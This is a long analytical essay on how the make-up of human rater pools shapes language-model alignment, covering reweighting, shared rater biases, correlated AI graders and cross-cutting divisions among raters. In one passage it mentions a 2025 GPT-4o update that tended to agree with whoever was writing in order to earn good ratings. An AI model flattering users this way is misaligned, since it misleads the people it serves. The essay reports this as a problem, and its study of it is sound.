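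In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, with an average of 3.1 raters per answer. Raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, counting differences of a single point on a five-point scale. The model trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic text than the one trained on men's, scoring 0.035 lower on the toxicity measure. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's.

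The groups supplied equal amounts of data, so headcount cannot explain these differences. But the differences are small, and raters within each group disagreed a great deal. The scores also came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as white or liberal raters would, models trained on those raters' data would look better for that reason alone.

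How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 0.242, about 53% more than the 0.158 from training on the majority's verdict. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed cut it by just 0.039. Keeping every rating also means training on more data, which could account for some of the gain. But averaging the ratings, which leaves one figure per answer, cut toxicity by 0.229, so the extra data is probably not the main reason. A less toxic model is not necessarily fairer to minorities, but the result suggests that a majority vote discards useful information even when the developer only wants safer text.

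### Reweighting raters to match a population

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that AI developers borrow two methods that survey researchers have long used when a sample doesn't resemble the public, recruiting to quotas and weighting the answers afterwards. Suppose a group is 20% of the population but only 50 of a pool's 1,000 raters, or 5%. The developer can weight each member's judgments by 20 / 5 = 4 and everyone else's by 80 / 95 ≈ 0.84, which raises the group's share of the total weight to 20%.

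After reweighting, fifty raters represent a fifth of the population, so their quirks also count four times as much as before. The weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average from 680 raters, although the developer paid for 1,000. Reweighting can't help a group with no members in the pool. It removes the injustice of being undercounted, but a 20% minority is still 20% of a perfectly weighted pool, and a majority that is hostile in the population stays hostile in the pool.

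Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried both remedies on PRISM. Their method borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by a lottery designed to meet quotas. One model learned from a panel of 145 raters that matched American adults on seven characteristics, including ethnicity, religion and education. A second learned from all 1,394 available raters, each weighted by their chance of being on such a panel. A third learned from all 1,394 without weights. The researchers then asked the models 3,000 questions based on a list of principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write, and GPT-5.2 judged which answers followed the principles best.

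The model trained on 145 raters beat the one trained on the unweighted pool in 61.8% of comparisons, with about a tenth of the data. The reweighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0%. This is weaker evidence than it first seems that a small representative panel is better than a large unrepresentative pool. The same paper proves that using a panel and reweighting the pool have the same training objective on average, over all the panels the lottery might draw. If representativeness explained the whole advantage, the reweighted model should have done about as well as the panel-trained model.

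Something else must have helped the small panel. The researchers drew only one such panel, and it may have done well by chance. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so the panel's model went through its data about 20 times and the others went through theirs twice. When they shortened its training, the order of the models stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little, which makes the extra passes a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out. Only 56 of the 145 panellists were in the United States, so the panel represented Americans less well than it matched their demographics.

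The 52.0% is therefore the better guide to what reweighting achieves, and it is a modest gain. In the unweighted pool, people who had rated more answers counted for more. The weighting also removed that difference, which may explain part of the gain.

### A claim that a group's numbers make no difference

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, argue that adding raters from a group is not enough to bring a model closer to that group. They compared four language models with the people who had rated a set of online comments for offensiveness. The largest group of raters, 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, was often among the groups the models resembled least. Lai and colleagues conclude that the size of the rater pool does not predict which groups a model will match.

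The study cannot show this. Its models were ordinary versions of Llama and Qwen that had not been trained on these ratings, so the number of African men in the pool could not have affected them. The African group was also only slightly larger than the next largest, which had 167 members.

Lai and colleagues also measured resemblance in an unusual way, building each model's profile only from cases in which its answer matched no human rater. They then took the quarter of raters closest to that profile and calculated what fraction of each group fell into it, so a typical group would score 25%. When the profiles came from three other datasets, African men scored about 21% to 22% and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania scored 28% to 29%, with almost no variation between models. Lai and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the models share a bias from their original training text. It could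 equally mean that the scores hardly depend on which model is tested. When the profiles came from the comments that these raters had judged, African men were the worst-matched of the ten groups for two of the four models and the second-best matched for another.

The suggestion about training text may still be right. A model that starts out far from a group's views has further to move, and the penalty for departing from the starting model discourages large changes. To find out whether more raters from the group would help, researchers would need to train copies of one model on ratings from pools that differ only in the group's share, then ask members of the group to judge the results.

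## Biases that raters share

Recruiting raters from more groups helps only when the groups judge differently. Raters from every group may like familiar wording, follow the same written instructions or ask the same chatbot for help. Wider recruitment doesn't remove the biases that result, just as joining districts into a larger republic doesn't remove a debtor majority that exists in every district.

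### Why averaging removes some errors and not others

Suppose an answer deserves 5 points out of 10, but its confident tone leads every rater to add a point. Individual raters also add or subtract a few points because of mood, haste or personal taste. As more raters are added, these individual errors cancel out, but the average approaches 6 instead of 5 because every rater added the same extra point.

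The effective number of raters puts a figure on this. It is the number of independent raters whose average would be as precise as that of the actual, correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if their errors are uncorrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. If each rater's errors have variance σ², the average of n independent raters has variance σ²/n. Correlation between the raters raises this to σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The formula gives the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance.

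| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.05 between raters' errors is very weak, since one rater's errors would explain only 0.25% of the variance in another's. Yet at that level, 1,000 raters and 1,000,000 raters are both equivalent to about 20 independent raters. The effective number of raters approaches 1/ρ as the pool grows, where ρ is the correlation, so a developer that wants an effective number above 20 has to lower the correlation.

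Kohli's figures allow a rough estimate for people. They come from a dataset in which 100 people answered each of several thousand short questions, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. Ten people's answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the type of question. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 and a ceiling of about 6 to 12 independent answers, however many people take part. But Kohli counts an answer as an error if it differs from the majority's, so the estimate misses a bias that nearly all 100 people share, because the biased answer would count as correct.

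Questions about values may have no right answer to measure errors against, though what the system's users would prefer is one workable standard. The effective number of raters also doesn't show who is harmed by a shared error, which depends on what the raters have in common.

### Familiar, long and agreeable answers

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They measured it in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then calculated how predictable each response's wording was, using two language models that had not yet been trained on ratings. The more predictable responses tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The effect's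 strength, α, was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, give or take 0.07.

Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. If predictable wording is also clearer, raters had a sound reason to prefer it, and part of the measured effect may not be a bias.

Even a mild preference for typical text can grow in training. If a response's score includes α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, then among equally good responses

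final probability is proportional to (starting probability)^(1 + α/λ)

Suppose the starting model sets 60% of its wedding stories in a church and 40% elsewhere, and the stories are equally good. Without typicality bias, the trained system would keep the 60–40 split. If α is 0.5, church weddings rise to 65% of the stories when λ is 1 and to 92% when λ is 0.1. The value of 0.5 is invented. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' estimates can't be used directly in the formula because they measured predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole response.

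When the typical answer and the rare one differ only in style, everyone loses a little variety. In the example of the wedding stories, couples who marry outside a church lose more than variety, even though no rater had anything against them.

The trained system can still write the rarer answers, but the user has to know to ask for several. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several responses together with their probabilities, they recovered about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before this training. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities as well worked about as well as simply asking for many answers, or slightly worse.

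Raters may not be the main cause of narrow answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces them to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. When its prompts called for an even spread over several options, models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. Raters and this training could both contribute, so a developer that changed only its rater pool might see little improvement.

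Raters also tend to favour longer answers. These take most users some extra time to read, and people who read slowly or in a second language need even more. Every rater is biased in the same direction, so recruiting more widely does little to remove the bias.

Raters also share a liking for agreement, but they want agreement with different opinions. If users rate replies to their own messages, a system can earn good ratings by agreeing with whoever is writing, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 tended to do. This makes the system worse for everyone without favoring any one group's opinions. If hired raters judge replies to other people's messages, each may prefer replies that match their own opinions, which would favor the opinions of the largest group.

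### Raters with the same employer or background

Developers hire many of their raters through intermediary firms. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, reports that workers at GlobalLogic helped to improve Google's Gemini models and that Covalen's Dublin offices provide services for Meta that include AI training. One firm can recruit workers in many countries. AlgorithmWatch contacted over 200 data workers on four continents for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier, a platform for such work, and its competitors. People who live far apart may work from the same guidelines, pass the same entry tests and lose pay for the same mistakes. Neither organisation measured how much more alike this makes their ratings.

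Researchers have tried to trace chatbots' overuse of certain words, most famously "delve", to a taste that raters share. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward listed human feedback among several possible causes, along with the text on which models first train. To test the feedback explanation, Juzek and Ward had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020 in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). The version that had learned from people's preferences used "underscore" as a verb about 125 times per million words, compared with 4 times for the version that had not. The two versions also differ in other training, so this comparison alone does not show that raters were responsible.

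Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, because technology companies often recruit raters there. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length on the same subject, and picked the one with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. If the preference is real, training could magnify it. If the system started out equally likely to write either abstract and λ were 0.1, the odds after training would be (52.4/47.6)^10, or about 2.6, and it would write the one with more of these words 72% of the time.

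The evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but tests whether the rate differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

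The experiment also could not explain such a preference. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. The words might also be more common in some regional forms of English, or hurried raters might take them as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward could not separate these explanations because they had no comparison group from the Global North.

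Overuse of "underscore" annoys readers but does no one serious harm. If the regional explanation is right, poorly paid workers in Africa would be shaping the English of richer users elsewhere, which is hardly oppression by a majority. Shared guidelines could do more harm. If a developer tells all its raters to mark down slang, the more careful raters are, the more consistently they will mark down answers in a minority's dialect.

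Raters who share a background still disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured how much members of the same group agreed about whether answers were toxic, on a scale where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.44 among Black raters and between 0.33 and 0.39 in the white, liberal, conservative, male and female groups.

### When every rater chooses from the same menu

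Even raters who judge independently can be unable to express what they want, because a language model writes the responses they compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no number of comparisons will reveal that anyone wanted a religious one.

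To find out how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts the researchers had written, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose among four replies to each. Three replies came from a set the researchers had prepared by hand, with one at each end of a scale of values and one in between. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply.

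The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to individual self-expression. In all five countries, people differed widely on both. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, every model's answers fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive ends, a region that covered only 41% of people's scores.

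That figure probably overstates the gap. The main analysis excluded every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama reply, so it ignored people's choices when they were content with what a model already offered. Each person's position also rests on only about 14 choices, so some of the spread must be due to chance. Another measurement in the paper avoids both problems. When a model wrote four independent replies to a prompt, the set included a traditional reply only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time.

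Such a menu of replies can leave out even a majority. Someone with traditional values may agree with most of their country and still never see a reply they would have chosen. A large and varied rater pool does not protect them, because raters who share their values can only pick the least unsuitable of the replies offered.

The remedy is to make the replies differ on purpose, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues call negatively correlated sampling. In this method, including one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely. The researchers asked a single model to generate four responses "that represent diverse values". The resulting sets included a traditional reply 60% of the time and a security-minded one 53% of the time.

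The researchers also tested whether the change helps training. They used GPT-4o instead of human raters to pick the reply that best fitted a given set of values, then trained models on its choices. When the replies came from ordinary sampling, the trained models expressed those values better than the original model only about half the time, as expected by chance, even when 21 different models had written the replies. When one model had written deliberately varied replies, the figure rose to about 70% to 90%.

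So the models can write the missing replies but usually don't. In Hindi, some of the 21 models already leaned further towards tradition and security. The team used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. One remaining weakness is that the method relies on the model to determine what counts as "diverse values", so the replies may still omit a small religion unless the developer names it.

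### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters who work alone but consult the same chatbot lose much of the advantage that Hume saw in deliberating separately. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports an experiment from about 2023 in which 161 workers on the recruitment platform Prolific summarised scientific abstracts, and roughly a third appeared to have used a language model. In a second experiment, asking workers directly not to use one and showing them the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%.

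More recent estimates of AI use among crowd workers vary widely. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

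Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found lower rates. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study looked for surveys completed by software, however, not for people who paste in a chatbot's answer. Its participants also had high approval ratings, and Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. The estimates of a third or more are therefore a better guide to what people do when a task involves writing.

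None of these studies measured how often raters ask a chatbot which of two responses is better. This would be harder to notice because a click leaves no writing style to detect. If a third of raters submitted the same chatbot's verdicts and the rest made independent errors, two random raters would both be copying one time in nine, so the average correlation would be about 0.11. The pool would then be worth at most nine independent raters, however large it was.

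Copying from a chatbot might even help on a factual task. In the 2023 experiment, summaries that looked AI-written kept 40% of the original's key terms, against 31% for the others. They also scored higher on a measure of similarity to one another, 46% against 27%. When the question is about values, copying disadvantages people whose views differ from the chatbot's. If religious raters submit a chatbot's verdict on a joke that would have offended them, the developer's records will still show a religiously diverse pool.

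### How many votes a panel of AI graders supplies

Developers that openly replace raters with language models face a stronger form of the same problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent test-takers would agree more than 33% of the time. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, which suggests that the overlap will not disappear as models improve.

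Other researchers have calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
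| Nine models on questions about pairs of sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |
| The same nine choosing the better response (Kohli) | 9 | 2.0 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 3.8 |
| Models and prompts in 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 2.6 |

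Agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than agreement among judges who err independently. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer about a pair of sentences, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Hossain and colleagues show that correlated errors can also mislead a developer comparing two systems. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that allowed for the correlation did not.

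A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, although the best single model matched or beat Kohli's panel. A more independent panel can also be less accurate. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges will all appear to err together when the key is wrong. This matters most for the strongest models, which make few other errors.

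Shared errors lower quality for everyone when the question is factual. The best available test of whether they also favour majorities found no consistent tilt. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' labels for toxic, offensive or polite text with labels from people of known gender, race and education. The estimated chance that a model agreed with a given group ranged only from 46% to 55%. The models agreed more with white raters about offensiveness, and more with non-white raters in one of the two toxicity datasets.

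That is reassuring about those broad groups, though the models are now old and the test did not cover religion. It is less reassuring about panels, because the three models generally leaned towards the same groups within each dataset, so combining them would not have balanced the result. A developer with one grader, or ten similar ones, may treat a minority well on one kind of question and badly on another, and can't tell which is which from the graders' agreement.

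### Tastes that converge through use

People's own judgments might also grow more alike if they all read and write with help from the same few AI systems. The evidence so far concerns writing more than taste. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Padmakumar and He, which found that help from a language model made different authors' texts more similar. Without that help, the same people may still write and judge as differently as ever. Word counts are also ambiguous evidence, because many of the words that chatbots overuse were becoming more popular anyway.

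Exposure may even push tastes away from what chatbots write. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, participants preferred the abstract with more overused words 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Perhaps they disliked the word because they had come to associate it with chatbots. The researchers had not planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

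If tastes do converge, the harm depends on the subject. A shared preference for the same adjectives would make the world duller but wouldn't oppress anyone. But if people of every background came to share a chatbot's idea of respectful talk about religion, recruiting raters from many religions would no longer bring in many opinions on the subject. The ratings would then lack the variety that Madison relied on, even though the raters' recorded backgrounds still differed.

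Repeated selection can make a minority disappear, as a simulation in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows. In it, a model learns from samples, produces new ones, and passes on those closest to a single reference. When each generation's samples replaced the previous ones, the smallest group in the mixture vanished in runs with 100 or 300 samples and almost vanished with 500. When the new samples were added to the old ones, the group shrank but the process as a whole stayed stable. The samples came from simple statistical distributions, not from people, so the simulation cannot show that human opinion is narrowing. It does give developers a reason to keep ratings from before chatbots were common, although Oko and colleagues warn that such ratings are mismatched with current models' responses.

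## Whether raters divide along the same lines on every question

A pool of raters can hold varied opinions and still outvote the same people on every subject. If the people outvoted on religion are also outvoted on politics, humour and manners, a varied pool treats them no better than a uniform one would. When the minority changes from subject to subject, everyone is outvoted on some subjects, but few people are outvoted on all of them.

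Political scientists call a lasting division in a population a cleavage. Two cleavages reinforce each other when they divide people into the same groups, as tribe and party did for Chewas and Tumbukas in Malawi. They cross-cut when they divide people into different groups, for instance when two churches have the same mix of rich and poor members.

### Why pluralists wanted cleavages to cross

In 1908 the German sociologist Georg Simmel described each person in a complex society as being at the intersection of many social circles. When those circles conflict, the person has to choose among them, and according to Frank Pinner's encyclopedia article *Cross Pressure*, Simmel thought these choices made someone an individual. But according to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, such a person also gives up the certainty of belonging to one group and has to live with some wavering.

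Later pluralists, who saw competition among many groups as a safeguard against tyranny, thought this wavering was good for democracy. The American political scientist David Truman argued in 1951 that interest groups avoid extreme positions when their members also belong to other groups. *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (Lipset, 1959) extended the argument to whole countries. In West Germany, religion drew a Catholic worker towards the Christian Democrats, while class drew him towards the Social Democrats. Lipset thought such a worker would probably vote for the Christian Democrats but tolerate the Social Democrats better than a middle-class Catholic would. In Austria before the Second World War, by contrast, religion, class and party all divided people into the same two camps. Each camp ran its own clubs and associations, and its members had little to do with the other side.

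Lipset added that people with mixed loyalties have an interest in protecting political minorities, presumably because they expect to be in the minority themselves on some question. His evidence consists mainly of examples, and Pinner doubted that mixed loyalties always have this effect. People who feel torn may weigh both sides carefully, but they may also lose interest in politics, or commit more firmly to one side to end the discomfort. Studies of American voters did find that those under cross pressure cared less about the result and were less likely to vote. But these studies relied on what voters said about their friends' opinions, and a strong partisan may wrongly believe that all their friends agree with them.

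Raters have less reason than voters to become tolerant, because they never have to live or bargain with the people they outvote. A Catholic socialist may still judge an answer about strikes more gently than other Catholics would. The pluralists' case for cross-cutting cleavages rests on arithmetic as well as tolerance, and the arithmetic applies to raters too.

### Five questions, each split 60 to 40

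Suppose raters answer five questions, and 60% are on the winning side of each. In one pool, the same 40% lose every time. In another, a person's side on one question doesn't predict their side on the next.

| Questions won | Same people always lose | Questions unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 26% |
| 5 | 60% | 8% |

The 1% is 0.4 to the fifth power. The average person wins three of the five questions in both pools, so dividing people differently on each question spreads the losses more evenly without reducing their total. A person's number of wins differs from three by an average of 2.4 in the first pool and 0.8 in the second.

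The political scientist Nicholas Miller worked out the general rule for two questions. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, measured satisfaction by the share of questions a person wins, and inequality by people's average distance from the mean:

inequality = 2 × (share of people in the majority on both questions) × (1 − average satisfaction)

Suppose raters split 60–40 on each of two questions, and a rater's satisfaction is the share of questions on which their side wins. Average satisfaction is always 0.6, but inequality, measured as the average gap in satisfaction between two randomly chosen raters, depends on how much the two majorities overlap. If the same people win both questions, inequality is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If the questions are unrelated, 36% of people win both, and inequality falls to about 0.36. If the majorities overlap as little as possible,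 20% win both, nobody loses both, and inequality falls to 0.16.

Miller thought this last pattern could not extend to many questions, because if questions 1 and 2 have few losers in common, and so do 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 must share many. That inference holds only in extreme cases. If raters are divided into ten equal groups and each group loses a different pair of five questions, every question still splits 60–40, only 10% of raters lose both of any two questions (16% would be expected by chance), and everyone wins exactly three. Equal treatment across many subjects is possible in principle, but having a large pool doesn't make it likely.

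Losses can also be shared unevenly when majorities shift from question to question. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives an example with five voters and three questions, each decided by three votes to two. Two voters win on every question. The other three each win on one and lose on two, so most voters lose most of the time, even though a majority gets its way on every question. Miller points out that each question had a different majority, so no single group imposed its will on the rest.

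The arithmetic also doesn't measure how much each loss matters to people. As with California's ballot measures, a minority can have a good overall record and still lose on the questions that matter most to it.

The difference between the two pools grows in the last step of AI training, when a weak penalty for departing from the starting model can turn a 60–40 split among raters into a 98–2 split in the model's answers. If the same 40% are in the minority on every question, they will almost never get the kind of answer they prefer on any subject. If raters' positions on different questions are unrelated, each rater will be disappointed on about two subjects out of five.

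### Measuring how far two divisions cross

In 1970 Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed a measure of how much two divisions cut across each other. *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (Selway 2011) defines it as the share of all pairs of people who are in the same group on one division and in different groups on the other.

A pool of 100 raters, half young and half old, half on the left and half on the right, contains 4,950 pairs. If all the young raters are on the left and all the old ones on the right, no pair matches in only one of age and politics, so the measure is 0. If 25 raters fall into each combination of age and politics, 1,250 pairs match only in age and 1,250 only in politics, so the measure is 2,500 / 4,950, or about 0.51. If the left has 40 young raters and 10 old ones, and the right has 10 young and 40 old, the measure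 is 1,600 / 4,950, or about 0.32.

Selway objects that this measure mixes up how far divisions cross with how many groups there are. Suppose a large society has ten ethnic groups of equal size, each spread evenly over the same ten religions. Ethnicity and religion are then unrelated, so the divisions cross as fully as they can, yet the Rae–Taylor measure is only 0.18. Selway's alternative is 1 minus Cramér's V, a standard statistic that runs from 0 when two divisions are unrelated to 1 when they coincide. All fully crossed societies score 1 on this measure, and the 40–10 example above would score 0.4.

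Neither measure was designed to identify losers, as Miller noted of Rae and Taylor's. Suppose two questions each split raters 60–40. In one pool, 32% of raters lose on both questions, and in another, nobody does. Selway's measure is one-third for both pools because it depends only on how strongly the two divisions are related, not on whether the losers on one question tend to lose or win on the other. Counting how often the same people lose is a better way to find out whether a pool protects minorities.

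These measures are more useful for comparing the make-up of populations. Selway calculated them for many countries, using race, language, religion, region and income. He found that economic growth was faster where these divisions cut across each other more, but slower where people were split into more subgroups. Growth is a poor guide to how a country treats its minorities, but the result suggests that how divisions overlap has its own effects, which a count of groups would miss.

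### How crossing divisions can give losers another chance

Pluralists believed that cross-cutting preferences keep democracies stable. In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), Miller observed that voting theorists associate essentially the same patterns of opinion with unstable results. He argued that this instability is good for losers, which gave him another reason to favour cross-cutting preferences.

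Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara vote on whether to fund a school and a road. Ann wants neither. Ben wants only the school, but would accept the road to get it. Cara wants only the road, but would accept the school to get it. If they vote on each project separately, both lose two to one. But Ben and Cara prefer both projects to neither, so together they can pass them as a package. Ann and Ben prefer the school alone to the package, so a proposal to drop the road would then pass. Ann and Cara prefer neither project to the school alone, so a proposal to drop the school would pass too. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and whoever lost the last vote can make a proposal that would win the next one.

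Such a cycle rules out permanent losers. If one voter lost every possible vote between two packages, the majority's preferences would be the exact reverse of that voter's ranking. One person's ranking contains no cycle, so its reverse can't contain one either. Miller expected people who might win next time to keep taking part instead of giving up on the system.

When raters divide along different lines on different questions, majority preferences can cycle, but they need not. With two unrelated 60–40 questions, 36% of people are in the majority on both, 16% are in the minority on both, and 48% are in the majority on only one. For the two minority positions to win as a package, more than 71% of that 48% must care more about the question on which they are in the minority. If the same 60% are in the majority on both questions, the minority positions cannot win as a package.

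Raters get little of this second benefit. They judge one pair of responses at a time rather than choosing between packages, so a rater who cares deeply about answers on religion and hardly at all about humour can't give way on humour in exchange for getting their way on religion. The developer chooses the questions, so a rater who loses can't come back with a better proposal. Even if the raters' preferences form a cycle, the reward model has to put all the responses in a single order. Only Miller's point about the sharing of losses carries over, and it holds only if raters divide along different lines on different subjects.

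### Which divisions appear in rater data

Some public datasets, such as DICES (Aroyo et al., 2023), include enough raters and enough information about them to show who disagrees with whom. In the smaller part of DICES, 123 people in the United States all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. In the larger part, 173 people in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 people judging each one.

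Homan and colleagues analysed DICES with multilevel models, which estimate differences between groups while allowing for each rater's habits and each conversation's content. They found that the effect of gender depended on race and ethnicity, most clearly among South Asian and East Asian women. Divisions that cut across each other spread out the losses, but they also create small subgroups with distinct views. A developer that balanced its pool by gender and, separately, by ethnicity could easily have too few of these women to detect how their ratings differ.

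Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked about 4,300 people in 21 countries how offensive they found online comments. Ratings differed substantially between regions of the world, partly because people differed in how much they cared about the moral concerns of preventing harm and preserving purity. These moral differences could create reinforcing divisions, since someone who cares a great deal about purity might disagree with most other raters about sex, drugs and blasphemy alike.

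Lai and colleagues calculated how often raters in these data chose a label other than the most common one. On average, 47% of a comment's raters did so, across 4,554 comments with about 32 raters each. In three other collections, with between five and six raters per item, the figure was 26% to 35%.

A rater who chose 3 on the five-point scale when most people chose 2 counted as disagreeing, so the 47% doesn't mean that nearly half of the raters hold minority views. Small panels, however, make disagreement look rarer than it is, because each rater is a larger part of the majority they are compared with. If a population splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, the average share of raters outvoted is about 30% in panels of five and 39% in panels of 33. An average also can't show whether some raters are outvoted constantly or everyone is outvoted about equally often.

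Raters divide by political opinion in a way that a scale from strict to lenient would not show. In a 2022 study of 641 participants, Sap and colleagues found that more conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to call posts written in African American English toxic. The same political camps oppose each other on both questions, but a developer that sorted raters by strictness would think the divisions were cross-cutting, because the stricter side on one question is the more lenient side on the other. If most raters followed the conservative pattern, a system trained on their ratings could allow more insults to Black users and also flag more of the posts that some of them write in African American English.

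### Why background predicts so little about one person

Fleisig and colleagues summarise other research suggesting that the usual demographic categories are weak predictors of how any one person will rate. Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2023 that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did little to help predict disagreement about hate speech. Biester and colleagues found no significant gender differences on several tasks. In their own earlier work, Fleisig and colleagues found that race mattered for judgments of hate speech but gender and education did not. People's use of social media, and whether they thought toxic content was a problem, were much more informative.

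These results are compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 52% of another, equally large group call a post offensive. Someone who guesses "offensive" for every rater will be right 56% of the time. Knowing each rater's group won't improve the guesses, because "offensive" is the better guess for both. An eight-point difference between groups can therefore fail to improve predictions about individuals, although it may matter a good deal when a developer trains on thousands of these judgments.

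Weak prediction mildly supports Madison's argument. If age, gender and education are poor predictors of people's ratings, those groups probably don't vote as blocs, and a group that holds a majority won't reliably outvote the rest. This fits Ali and colleagues' finding that raters from the same group agreed with one another only moderately.

But a persistent minority doesn't have to be a demographic group. If people who take online abuse seriously are 40% of a pool, they may be outvoted whenever the subject is harassment, slurs or threats, whatever their age or gender. A developer that checked only demographic balance would see that the outvoted raters were a demographic mix and conclude that raters divide along different lines on different questions. Language can create hidden groups too. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on image labellers in Venezuela whose "errors" arose because some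 Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. Such workers would be wrong by the developer's standard whenever those words came up.

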